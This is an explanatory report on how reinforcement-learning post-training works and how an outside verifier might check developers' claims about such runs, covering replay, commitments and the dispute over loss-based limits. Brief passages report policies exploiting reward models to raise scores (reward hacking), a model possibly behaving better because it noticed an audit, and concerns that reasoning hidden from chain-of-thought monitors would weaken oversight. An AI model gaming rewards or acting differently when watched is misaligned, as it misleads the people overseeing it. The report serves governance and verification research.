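# Verifying Reinforcement-Learning Post-Training of AI Models

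## What happens in a reinforcement-learning run, and what does verifying one mean?

Reinforcement-learning post-training is a late stage in building a large language model. In the earlier pre-training stage, the model learns to continue text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a set of tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and a training program adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. AI companies use this method to train models to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests, solve mathematical problems and operate software.

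Verifying such a run means that a verifier checks whether what the developer says about the run is true. The developer is the company that runs the training, and the verifier is an outside party, such as a regulator or an inspector under an international agreement. A developer might claim that a run started from a certain model or stayed under a certain amount of computation. Few technical methods exist for testing such claims. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, point out that the European Union's threshold on training compute relies on developers' own reports. They propose a system of zero-knowledge proofs, which would convince a verifier that a computation took place as stated without revealing the data or the model. Their design covers only pre-training, and they leave reinforcement learning as an open problem.

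### Fixed text and generated text

A language model reads and writes tokens, pieces of text roughly as long as a short word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In pre-training, the training program feeds the model passages from a stored collection of text. It takes the probability p that the model gave to the actual next token and computes a loss of −log p. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39 and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, so lowering the loss makes the actual next token more likely. The program calculates how each weight affects the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. The text is all stored before the run starts and the model's outputs don't affect which text comes next, so a developer could in principle list every batch in advance.

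Supervised fine-tuning applies the same loss to example conversations. Simini (2026), in *LLM Post-Training*, a lecture at the US Argonne National Laboratory, explains that developers go beyond this step because the loss can pull a model towards a given text but cannot push it away from a particular bad answer. The loss also does not distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one that sounds similar.

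In reinforcement learning the model writes the text on which it then trains. The model in its current version is the policy, and one complete attempt by the policy at a task, including its reasoning and any use of tools, is a rollout. Each step of the run goes round the same loop:

1. The training system draws a batch of prompts from a stored set of tasks.
2. The generator, software built for producing text quickly, runs the policy several times on each prompt and records the rollouts.
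3. The grader gives each rollout a score, the reward.
4. The system converts rewards into advantages, which express how much better or worse a rollout did than some expected level.
5. The trainer, a separate piece of software, computes new weights from the rollouts and their advantages.
6. The trainer sends the new weights to the generator.

In the second stage, the generator draws each token at random according to the policy's probabilities, rather than always picking the most likely one. Repeated attempts at the same prompt therefore differ, and some succeed while others fail.

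*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a run of this kind in unusual detail, because volunteers around the world supplied the machines that generated the rollouts. The model had 32 billion weights, also called parameters. Each step used 16 answers to each of 256 prompts, or 4,096 rollouts, which the trainer split into eight batches of 512, updating the weights after each batch. Sending the 62 gigabytes of new weights to the generating machines took 14 minutes on average. Meanwhile, the machines kept generating rollouts with their existing weights, so the trainer learned from rollouts produced by a policy two or more steps old. This lag is called staleness. In a test on a much smaller model, a lag of up to four steps did not change how the rewards grew, which helps to explain why developers accept it. A verifier therefore needs to know which version of the weights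 produced each rollout, since it may not have been the current one.

### How a score changes the weights

The trainer's calculation rests on the policy gradient. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, gives it in a form that applies to each token of a rollout:

change in weights ∝ A · ∇ log π(token | context)

Here π(token | context) is the probability that the policy gives to the token, given everything before it. The gradient ∇ log π is the direction to shift the weights to make this token more likely. The advantage, A, is a single number that shifts the weights in that direction if it is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. Pre-training fits the same formula, with tokens taken from stored text and A always set to 1.

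Multiplying by the raw reward would also work on average, but the updates would vary widely from batch to batch, since each batch holds only a small random sample of what the policy might write. Subtracting a baseline, roughly the reward expected on that prompt, reduces this variation. Lambert shows that the subtraction does not change the average direction of the update, provided that the baseline does not depend on the answer being scored.

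Generation is expensive, and developers therefore like to make several updates from one batch of rollouts. After the first update, though, the policy is no longer the one that wrote them. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed that repeated updates on the same data often changed a policy so much as to ruin it. Their remedy, PPO for short, keeps track of a ratio ρ for every token: its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the rollout. The trainer then maximises, on average over the tokens,

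min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range by the nearest end of it. With ε = 0.2, a value the inventors suggested, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose that a token had probability 0.40 when the generator wrote it and has 0.52 now, so that ρ = 1.3. If its advantage is +1, the expression is the smaller of 1.3 and 1.2, which is 1.2. That is a constant, so the token no longer contributes to the update, because the policy has already moved far enough in the rewarded direction. If the advantage is −1, the expression is the smaller of −1.3 and −1.2, which is the unclipped −1.3. The token still contributes, and the update lowers its probability, which had risen when it should have fallen. A ratio of 0.7 with an advantage of −1 gives −0.8, which is again a constant. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the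 best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without clipping or any other restraint. When the advantage is negative, however, clipping does not limit a large ratio. Jaghouar and colleagues traced sudden instabilities in language models to this gap and capped the ratio at 4 in such cases. Clipping also makes the updates harder to check, since a tiny difference in a probability can decide whether a token contributes.

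PPO normally takes its baseline from a value model, a second network, often as large as the policy, which learns to predict the reward to come at each token. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematical reasoning, does away with that network. The generator writes a group of rollouts for the same prompt, and the group supplies its own baseline. For a rollout with reward r,

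A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If a model generates four rollouts for one prompt and the grader marks only the first and last correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, and since every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, the standard deviation is also 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, including the tokens of any false start that the model later corrected.

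If the last rollout had also failed, the rewards would be 1, 0, 0, 0 and the mean 0.25. The advantage of the first rollout would rise from 1 to 1.73, although nothing about that rollout had changed, and the other three would each get −0.58. To recompute one advantage, a verifier therefore needs every reward in the group and the exact formula. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, gives a formula in which the standard deviation divides by the group size, as in the calculation above. Much statistical software divides by one less than the group size, which would change the ±1 of the first example to ±0.87.

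When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. Jaghouar and colleagues discarded such groups and generated more rollouts until they had a full batch. The trainer therefore receives only a selected subset of the generated rollouts.

Many runs penalize the policy for drifting from a reference model, a frozen copy usually saved before the reinforcement learning began. The trainer compares the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the same tokens and subtracts a multiple of the difference from the objective. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) set that multiple to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models have since switched the penalty off.

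### Where the reward comes from

The loop stays nearly the same whatever does the grading. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. The developer trains a reward model, usually another language model with a numerical output, to predict those choices, then uses it to score the rollouts. The developer can therefore score millions of answers using human judgements of a limited number. This suits tasks without a definite right answer. Lambert gives the example of explaining opportunity cost to an economics student, where clarity and completeness matter.

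Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces human feedback with feedback from an AI model. The model can score rollouts directly or supply comparisons that the developer uses to build a reward model. DeepSeek used comparisons to build its reward model for helpfulness. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled to offset any bias toward the answer shown first. The team averaged the four judgements, discarded pairs with too small a difference, and trained the reward model on the remaining 66,000 pairs.

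Rule-based reinforcement learning uses a fixed program as the grader. If the task is to sum all primes below 20, the policy can reason in any way but must put its final answer in an agreed format. The program extracts the answer and gives a reward of 1 if it equals 77 and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, the grader runs the submitted code against tests, such as whether a Fibonacci function returns 55 for an input of 10. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model using only rule-based rewards, one for correctness and one for format. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the company avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies learn to exploit them, raising the score without giving better answers.

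Real runs mix these sources, so a run's "reward function" can be a collection of programs and networks that changes during training. The final reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 lasted 1,700 steps. Rules graded the reasoning tasks, and reward models for general conversation were added only for the last 400 steps.

People often group direct preference optimisation (DPO) with these methods, but it has no such loop. It takes stored pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and adjusts the weights to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Nothing generates or scores text while the weights change. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list DPO among the reinforcement-learning methods that their proof system cannot yet handle. But the obstacle they name is that the model being trained generates its own training inputs. This does not happen when DPO uses a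 finished set of pairs, so verifying it is more like verifying supervised fine-tuning.

Papers on reinforcement learning often call the grader a "verifier". For example, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes rewards "defined by a verifier", meaning a function that tests whether two answers are equivalent. The INTELLECT-2 paper uses the word both for the programs that mark mathematics and for the party that audits the generating machines. Rule-based reinforcement learning is also called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term that Lambert and his co-workers coined. In RLVR, the answer to the task is verifiable, but an outsider may have no evidence of which model wrote the answers or whether the marking program ran. To avoid confusion, this report uses "grader" for whatever assigns the score and "verifier" only for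 the outside party.

### An example run

An invented run, designed only for arithmetic, gives the quantities a definite size. No company trained it.

| Quantity | Example run |
|---|---|
| Parameters of the policy | 32 billion |
| Steps | 1,000 |
| Prompts per step | 256 |
| Rollouts per prompt | 16 |
| Tokens per rollout | 8,000 |
| Rollouts per step | 4,096 |
| Rollouts in the run | 4,096,000 (about 4.1 million) |
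| Tokens in the run | 32.8 billion (about 33 billion) |

The example's model size and batch size match those of INTELLECT-2. Its number of rollouts is also of a realistic order of magnitude for an early-2025 reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million rollouts, with 512 in each of its 10,400 steps. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of the example policy's weights takes up 64 gigabytes.

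The example run's rollouts are short by the standards of late 2026. In a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) showed figures from one day of a production run at Microsoft AI. The median rollout took 7 minutes and a single turn in mathematics and science, and 93 minutes and 249 turns in software engineering. Lambert estimated that the longer rollouts were probably millions of tokens each. A calculation based on the example run is therefore a fair guide to a run on mathematical problems but an underestimate for one that trains a software agent.

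### Commitments, replay and two kinds of error

Most proposals for checking a training run begin by having the developer commit early to a record of the run, so that later changes can be detected. The basic tool is a cryptographic hash function, a public procedure that turns any file, from a single reward to 64 gigabytes of weights, into a short value called a hash. The common hash function SHA-256 produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit of the file gives a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. The machines in the INTELLECT-2 run used SHA-256 to confirm that they had downloaded the same weights the trainer sent.

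A developer can commit to a file by publishing its hash. The file stays private, but if the developer later gives a verifier an altered version, the hashes will not match. A small file, however, can be guessed from its hash. The rewards of four rollouts under a pass-or-fail grader have only 16 possible combinations, so anyone could hash all 16 and see which hash matches. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random number to the file before hashing it, and discloses the number when it later discloses the file.

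A Merkle tree lets a verifier check any one of the run's 4.1 million rollouts without receiving the rest. With a single hash of them all, the developer would have to hand over every rollout before the verifier could check any. To build a tree for four rollouts a, b, c and d, the developer hashes each one, then hashes the first two hashes together and the last two together, and hashes those two results to get the root. The developer needs to publish only the root. To show that c belongs to the record, the developer supplies c, the hash of d and the joint hash of a and b. The verifier uses these to recompute the root and checks that it matches the published one. The number of hashes needed to check a rollout grows by one each time the number of rollouts doubles. In the example run, it is 12 hashes, or 384 bytes, for the 4,096 rollouts of one step, and 22 hashes, or 704 bytes, for the whole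 run.

In the scheme of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the developer publishes a single value before training starts. This value combines the hash of a technical specification with the Merkle roots of the dataset and of the initial weights. A reinforcement-learning developer could commit to the prompts and starting weights in the same way, but not to the rollouts, which do not exist yet. The three researchers acknowledge that a developer could commit to a consistent record of computations that never took place, so they want an independent observer on the cluster's network.

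The verifier tests the contents by replay, which means running a recorded piece of the computation again from the same starting point and comparing the results. *Training Witnesses* (2026) formally describes a run as a chain of deterministic steps, each of which turns the current weights, the state of the optimiser (the running averages that the trainer keeps from earlier updates) and a batch of data into the next weights and state. Random seeds count as part of the data and the state, and the developer commits to the code by its hash. The verifier doesn't have to repeat the whole chain. In *OVIG* (2026), an auditing scheme for training, the developer commits to a saved state at regular intervals, and a committee replays an interval from the saved state at its start. With a saved state every 50 steps, the example run would have 20 intervals. *ReplayAudit* (2026) likewise combines sealed records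 with the replay of sampled intervals, for companies that pay others to fine-tune a model. In reinforcement learning, replay involves several separate tasks, because running the trainer again on the recorded rollouts doesn't show whether the stated policy wrote them or whether the grader gave the recorded scores.

Even an honest replay may not match the original run exactly. Processors round after every arithmetic operation, so the order in which numbers are added affects the sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in an order that can vary with the hardware and software. The verifier must either require a set-up that fixes the order or accept results that are close but not identical.

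A check can therefore pass a false claim, which cryptographers call a failure of soundness, or fail a true one, a failure of completeness. Allowing a wider margin for rounding reduces false alarms but gives a dishonest developer more room to cheat. Both errors matter because a run is so large. Suppose a verifier replays a random 1% of the example run's rollouts (40,960) with a test that wrongly flags one honest rollout in 10,000. An honest developer should expect about four flags and, if a single flag meant failure, would fail about 98% of the time. If the developer had falsified ten rollouts, the sample would miss all ten about 90% of the time, even if the test always recognised a falsified rollout.

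## Why does frontier capability now depend so much on reinforcement learning?

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published the pre-training losses of their successive models, which AI companies rarely share. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Comparing these losses with the models' scores on capability tests gives a rough idea of how much ability developers add after pre-training, and so of how much a verifier would miss by checking pre-training alone.

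### Equal loss, unequal capability

Before any reinforcement learning, the companies measure the model's loss on text it did not see in training. OpenAI uses a fixed sample of its own code, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR. The average loss per token is also called log-perplexity. On OpenAI's scale, a loss of 0.904 means that the model typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 40%, and 0.761 means about 47%.

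For capability, Kaplan used Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI built the index on the assumption that each model has a single number for its capability, much as a chess player has an Elo rating. Each benchmark has one number for its difficulty and another for how quickly it saturates. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, reported these figures from Kaplan's charts:

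| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
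| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points below it. Epoch AI found that the best models on the public index have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals roughly a year and a half of progress. A verifier who had checked only the pre-training of those two models would have judged them nearly equal.

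The losses are comparable only within one company. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. Anthropic also splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token, according to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). The capability scores are also hard to compare, because Anthropic tested Claude with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with the public ones. The online reference page *Epoch AI* warns that Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public index, because most of the benchmarks used are internal. The difference is small for at least the two reasoning models, which Epoch AI itself scores at 142.7 for o1 and 147.1 for o3.

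It is harder to say how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits it with much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. But o1 and o3, unlike GPT-4o, also write a long chain of thought before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, accounts for 7.6 of the 10.5 points that separate the three Sonnets. Reinforcement learning made long reasoning productive, so the gain depends on it, but part of the gain also depends on extra computation each time someone uses the model.

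Pre-training has also started to improve faster. Anthropic's loss fell by 0.034 between the first Claude, in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then by 0.042 between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5.2. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses and found a fall of about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year since. This acceleration could be partly an artefact, since OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of unseen code is small. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) interprets the same data as showing that, except for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Pre-training then began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Pre-training seems to have mattered sooner at Google, since The Information attributed the strength of Gemini 3, released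 in November 2025, to better pre-training.

The claim that capability comes mainly from reinforcement learning fits 2024 and 2025 better than 2026. In Anthropic's 2026 figures, a lower loss usually goes with a higher score, though the internal August model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 and scored 1.6 points lower. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes the two stages as complementary, with pre-training giving the model knowledge and post-training letting it use that knowledge.

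### The dispute over limiting loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses to support a proposal for slowing AI development. He argues that developers mostly harness intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a model to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of text. On this view, better compression is the main source of surprising new abilities, so loss could warn of abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Loss also covers many abilities in one number, saturates less easily than a benchmark, and can be measured before the reinforcement-learning stage, which may carry risks of its own.

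Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provided earlier evidence for this approach in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They proposed studying models' abilities in terms of pre-training loss instead of size or training compute, and compared models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of data, that had reached the same loss.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best internal model was at 0.732 in November and would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the rate Cotra and Denain fitted. Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. One possible milestone is developing a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's chain of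 thought for signs of misbehaviour.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it as the basis for a limit. His first objection is the gap between loss and capability. A loss limit set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. A low loss suggests that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but a high loss does not rule out much greater ability. Pachocki had anticipated this problem. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that he raised himself, including that loss does not account for advances outside pre-training. Kaplan and Pachocki disagree mainly about how much weight to give loss.

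Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no downside. It could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pre-training, or add a second training objective, without weakening the model that reinforcement learning eventually produces. Customers do not pay for a low loss, whereas making a model look worse on capability tests would mean either selling a worse product or lying about the results. As an extreme example, Larsen and colleagues describe a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be very capable. They think that competent auditors would catch such obvious tricks, but some changes would be hard to classify because a developer might have good reasons to train on an objective other than predicting the next token.

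The third objection matters most for verification. Kaplan argues that if a limit applied only to pre-training, developers would apply more intensive reinforcement learning to smaller, cheaper pre-trained models. They might even move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement-learning stage. The developer decides where one stage ends and the next begins, so a verifier who checked only the part labelled "pre-training" could miss the kind of training the limit was meant to restrict.

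Kaplan also thinks this shift would make models less safe. Anthropic trains on thousands of reinforcement-learning environments (sets of tasks with their graders), and a flaw in the reward of even one can teach a model to pursue the score in ways nobody intended. He reports that in an automated audit of four models that went through post-training together, misalignment scores (lower is better) fell as the pre-trained model got stronger: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan says. There are only four models, and Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it noticed the audit.

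OpenAI is worried about the opposite risk. Models with a lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes chain-of-thought monitoring less useful. Kaplan accepts the finding but expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they monitor. Neither side has shown which risk is greater.

Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone could plausibly turn today's pre-trained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They would still welcome a limit on loss, because it would slow development somewhat and developers could add other limits later. But if they are right about post-training, such a limit would leave the most important training unchecked unless someone could also verify reinforcement learning.

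### A scaling law for both stages

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts performance from quantities such as compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents one that covers pre-training and reinforcement learning together. Fitting it required many runs with different amounts of each, which would be far too expensive with frontier models, so the researchers used models trained on chess.

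They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, with four tokens for each move. They then fine-tuned the models on chess puzzles. Each training example listed several ways in which the game might continue and then gave the solution, so the model learned to consider some lines of play before choosing a move. Finally, they trained the models with GRPO on puzzles, giving a reward of 1 if the model found every move of the solution and 0 if it made any mistake. They ran 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning and fitted this law:

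R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles the model solves in a single attempt, L is the pre-training loss, N is the number of parameters and T is the number of pre-training tokens. C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The term f(L) is the value of R for a model with loss L when C equals C_ref, and g is the gain in R from each tenfold increase in C. If g were 0.05, a model that solved 40% of the puzzles would solve 45% with ten times the compute and 50% with a hundred times.

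Models with a lower pre-training loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and the rank correlation strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99 as that amount grew. Models pre-trained on more tokens also improved faster during reinforcement learning.

The law helps to reconcile Pachocki's argument with Kaplan's. When two models receive the same reinforcement learning, loss is a good guide to which will be more capable, as Pachocki would expect. But models with equal loss can end up with very different capabilities, as GPT-4o and o3 did, when developers spend very different amounts on reinforcement learning or get better at it.

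Shen and colleagues also asked how to divide a fixed compute budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. With a small budget, nearly all of it should go to pre-training, because reinforcement learning works badly on a weak model. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. The fitted law gives a similar trend across model sizes, with the share rising from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million.

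These percentages are a poor guide to frontier models. Chess needs a vocabulary of only 81 tokens, and every puzzle has an exact answer. The largest budget in the extrapolation was 10²¹ operations, while a frontier model can take around 10²⁶, a hundred thousand times as many. The extrapolation also uses a formula in which every tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain. Shen and colleagues expect the true curve to flatten eventually, but they had enough data to fit the flattening only for the 20-million-parameter model. They repeated part of the study with a 1-billion-parameter language model, pre-trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. Again, lower loss predicted better results after reinforcement learning, and models pre-trained on more tokens improved faster. These results support the general pattern but not any particular division of compute.

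In the chess models, reinforcement learning clearly improved the chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt. But with 16 attempts per puzzle, the larger models gained almost nothing from it and sometimes got slightly worse, while extra pre-training often helped more. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves. Much of the benefit was therefore reliability, which matters a lot for a model that has to complete hundreds of steps in a row.

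### Compute shares and the sceptical case

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argues that reinforcement learning uses compute very inefficiently, partly because a reward carries so little information. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a model can learn at most about 16 bits from one token of pre-training text, enough to pick out one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. This maximum falls to about 11 bits once the model knows how common each token is. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most 1 bit for a whole rollout. In the example run, with 8,000 tokens per rollout, that is 88,000 times less information per token than 11 bits. The comparison overstates the disadvantage, because many of the bits in ordinary text concern details of wording, while the reward indicates whether the model solved the problem.

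Ord also estimated the returns to reinforcement learning from OpenAI's charts of o1's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. Multiplying the compute used for answering by 100 raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Multiplying the compute used for reinforcement learning by 100 raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. At that rate, matching the gain from a 100-fold increase in answering compute would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later chart for o3 fits this estimate, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement-learning compute grew 10,000-fold. Using outside estimates of how answering compute trades off against pre-training compute, Ord concluded that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need about a million times as much reinforcement learning.

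The first gains from scaling up reinforcement learning still added little to the total cost of training, because developers had started by spending so little on it. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training, or by about 9%. Once the two stages cost the same, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pre-training, which is a 5.5-fold increase. Ord wrote in October 2025 that developers were close to that point and that one more tenfold increase would probably be the last cheap one.

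The example run shows how small reinforcement learning's share of compute can be. By a common rule of thumb, generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes about 6. For 32 billion parameters and 33 billion tokens, that comes to about 8.4 × 10²¹ operations. Pre-training the same model on 10 trillion tokens would have taken 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, about 230 times as many. Longer rollouts can close the gap. With the same number of rollouts but 1.8 million tokens in each, reinforcement learning would take about as many operations as pre-training. Lambert's estimate for long software-engineering rollouts at Microsoft was in the millions of tokens each.

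Developers disclose little about how they divide compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning. OpenAI removed the compute figures from the axes of its o1 charts. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart suggesting that reinforcement learning had taken about as much compute as pre-training. Ord thought at the time that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that level, which would leave pre-training as their largest block of training compute. More recently, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took less than 10²⁶ operations in total to train, the threshold in several American AI laws. Kaplan added that better algorithms have contributed so much that total compute is now a weaker indicator of a model's capability than its pre-training loss.

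Reinforcement learning can greatly change a model's capability with a small share of its training compute. Ord estimated that reinforcement learning for the first reasoning models used roughly 1% as much compute as pre-training, yet o1 scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o at the same loss. A verifier who ignored every stage that used less than 5% of a model's training compute would have missed the reinforcement learning that made o1 a reasoning model.

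Ord's estimate is weakest as a forecast. It rests mainly on one company's results on one mathematics competition, and it describes the gains from more compute when the training method stays about the same, but developers keep changing the method. Microsoft AI (2026) describes the reinforcement learning of its MAI-Thinking-1 model as built for "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps", which means that each multiplication of training brings a steady gain. That is consistent with Ord's point that progress needs ever larger multiples, but it also shows that a developer can design a method that keeps improving the model for longer.

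Data on overall progress support the importance of reasoning models but do not show how efficient their training is. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. On its index, models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year, compared with 14 for the frontier. The timing fits only loosely, since Epoch AI dates the acceleration on that index to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Scores also kept rising after Ord's warning, from 149 for o3 to 186.3 for Anthropic's internal model of November 2026, but pre-training improved quickly over the same period. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that rise came from reinforcement learning without knowing how each model's compute was divided.

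## Which claims about a run would need checking, and for whom?

Cotra noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. An outsider checking this would first need to know how each company had slowed down, because using fewer chips, running fewer steps and starting the next run later each leave different evidence. Cotra's broader complaint is that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, so she worries that talk of auditing is premature. Claims about a training run are easier to make precise, since they concern events on particular machines.

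### What a developer might claim

| Subject of the claim | Example | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | The run took less than 10²² operations | Records of chip use and an agreed rule for what counts |
| Ingredients | The run used this starting model, this grader and these tasks | Early commitments and replay of sampled steps |
| Absence of a practice | No task involved designing pathogens | A complete record and assurance that nothing happened outside it |
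| Output | The weights now serving customers came from this run | A comparison of the final checkpoint with the weights on the serving machines |

Pre-training loss supports none of these claims because, as Kaplan points out, it does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage.

Commitments work best for claims about a run's inputs, because the starting weights, the grading program and the task set can all exist before the run starts. But the claims have to be exact. DeepSeek changed the mix of graders partway through R1's final stage, so an accurate description of the grader for that stage would have to say which mix was used when.

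Showing that a run included no forbidden training is harder. Even a large number of permitted rollouts can't prove the claim, because a single forbidden one would disprove it. If the example run never repeats a prompt, it uses 256,000 prompts, few enough for software to screen them all for a forbidden subject. But a prompt may not reveal what the model learns from it. A task about making a protein more stable could serve medicine or a weapons programme, so the two sides would need to agree beforehand on a test for what is forbidden.

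A claim that a model had no reinforcement learning has another loophole. A developer could train one model by reinforcement learning and then fine-tune a second on the first one's answers. The second model would acquire much of the ability that reinforcement learning gave the first, without undergoing any itself. DeepSeek did this openly when it fine-tuned smaller models on text written by R1. A ban would therefore have to cover where the training text came from as well as the training method.

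A verifier can check the claim about output by comparing two hashes if the weights are unchanged, but developers often change them before deployment. Storing each parameter of the example policy in one byte instead of two, to make it cheaper to run, would shrink the file from 64 gigabytes to 32 and give it an unrelated hash. The developer would have to commit to the conversion procedure too, so that the verifier could repeat it. Even then, a match shows only which weights were on the machine at the time of the check.

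### Who would ask

Trager (2025), in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, distinguishes two tasks called "verification". Computer scientists usually mean checking a system they control. In the other task, someone else controls the system and tries to convince the verifier that it has certain properties, which adds further technical problems. Trager also explains why rivals would want such checks. If a new safety technique makes every level of performance safer, competing companies may use the gain to increase performance unless each can be sure the others are holding back too.

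A regulator mostly needs to know whether the tested model is the one on sale and how much total compute was used, because total compute often decides whether a law applies. It can demand documents and punish false statements, so it does not need every claim proved mathematically. Trager suggests that companies renting out computing power could act as intermediaries, as banks do in financial regulation. A cloud company's records of chip use would give the regulator a compute figure that did not come from the developer.

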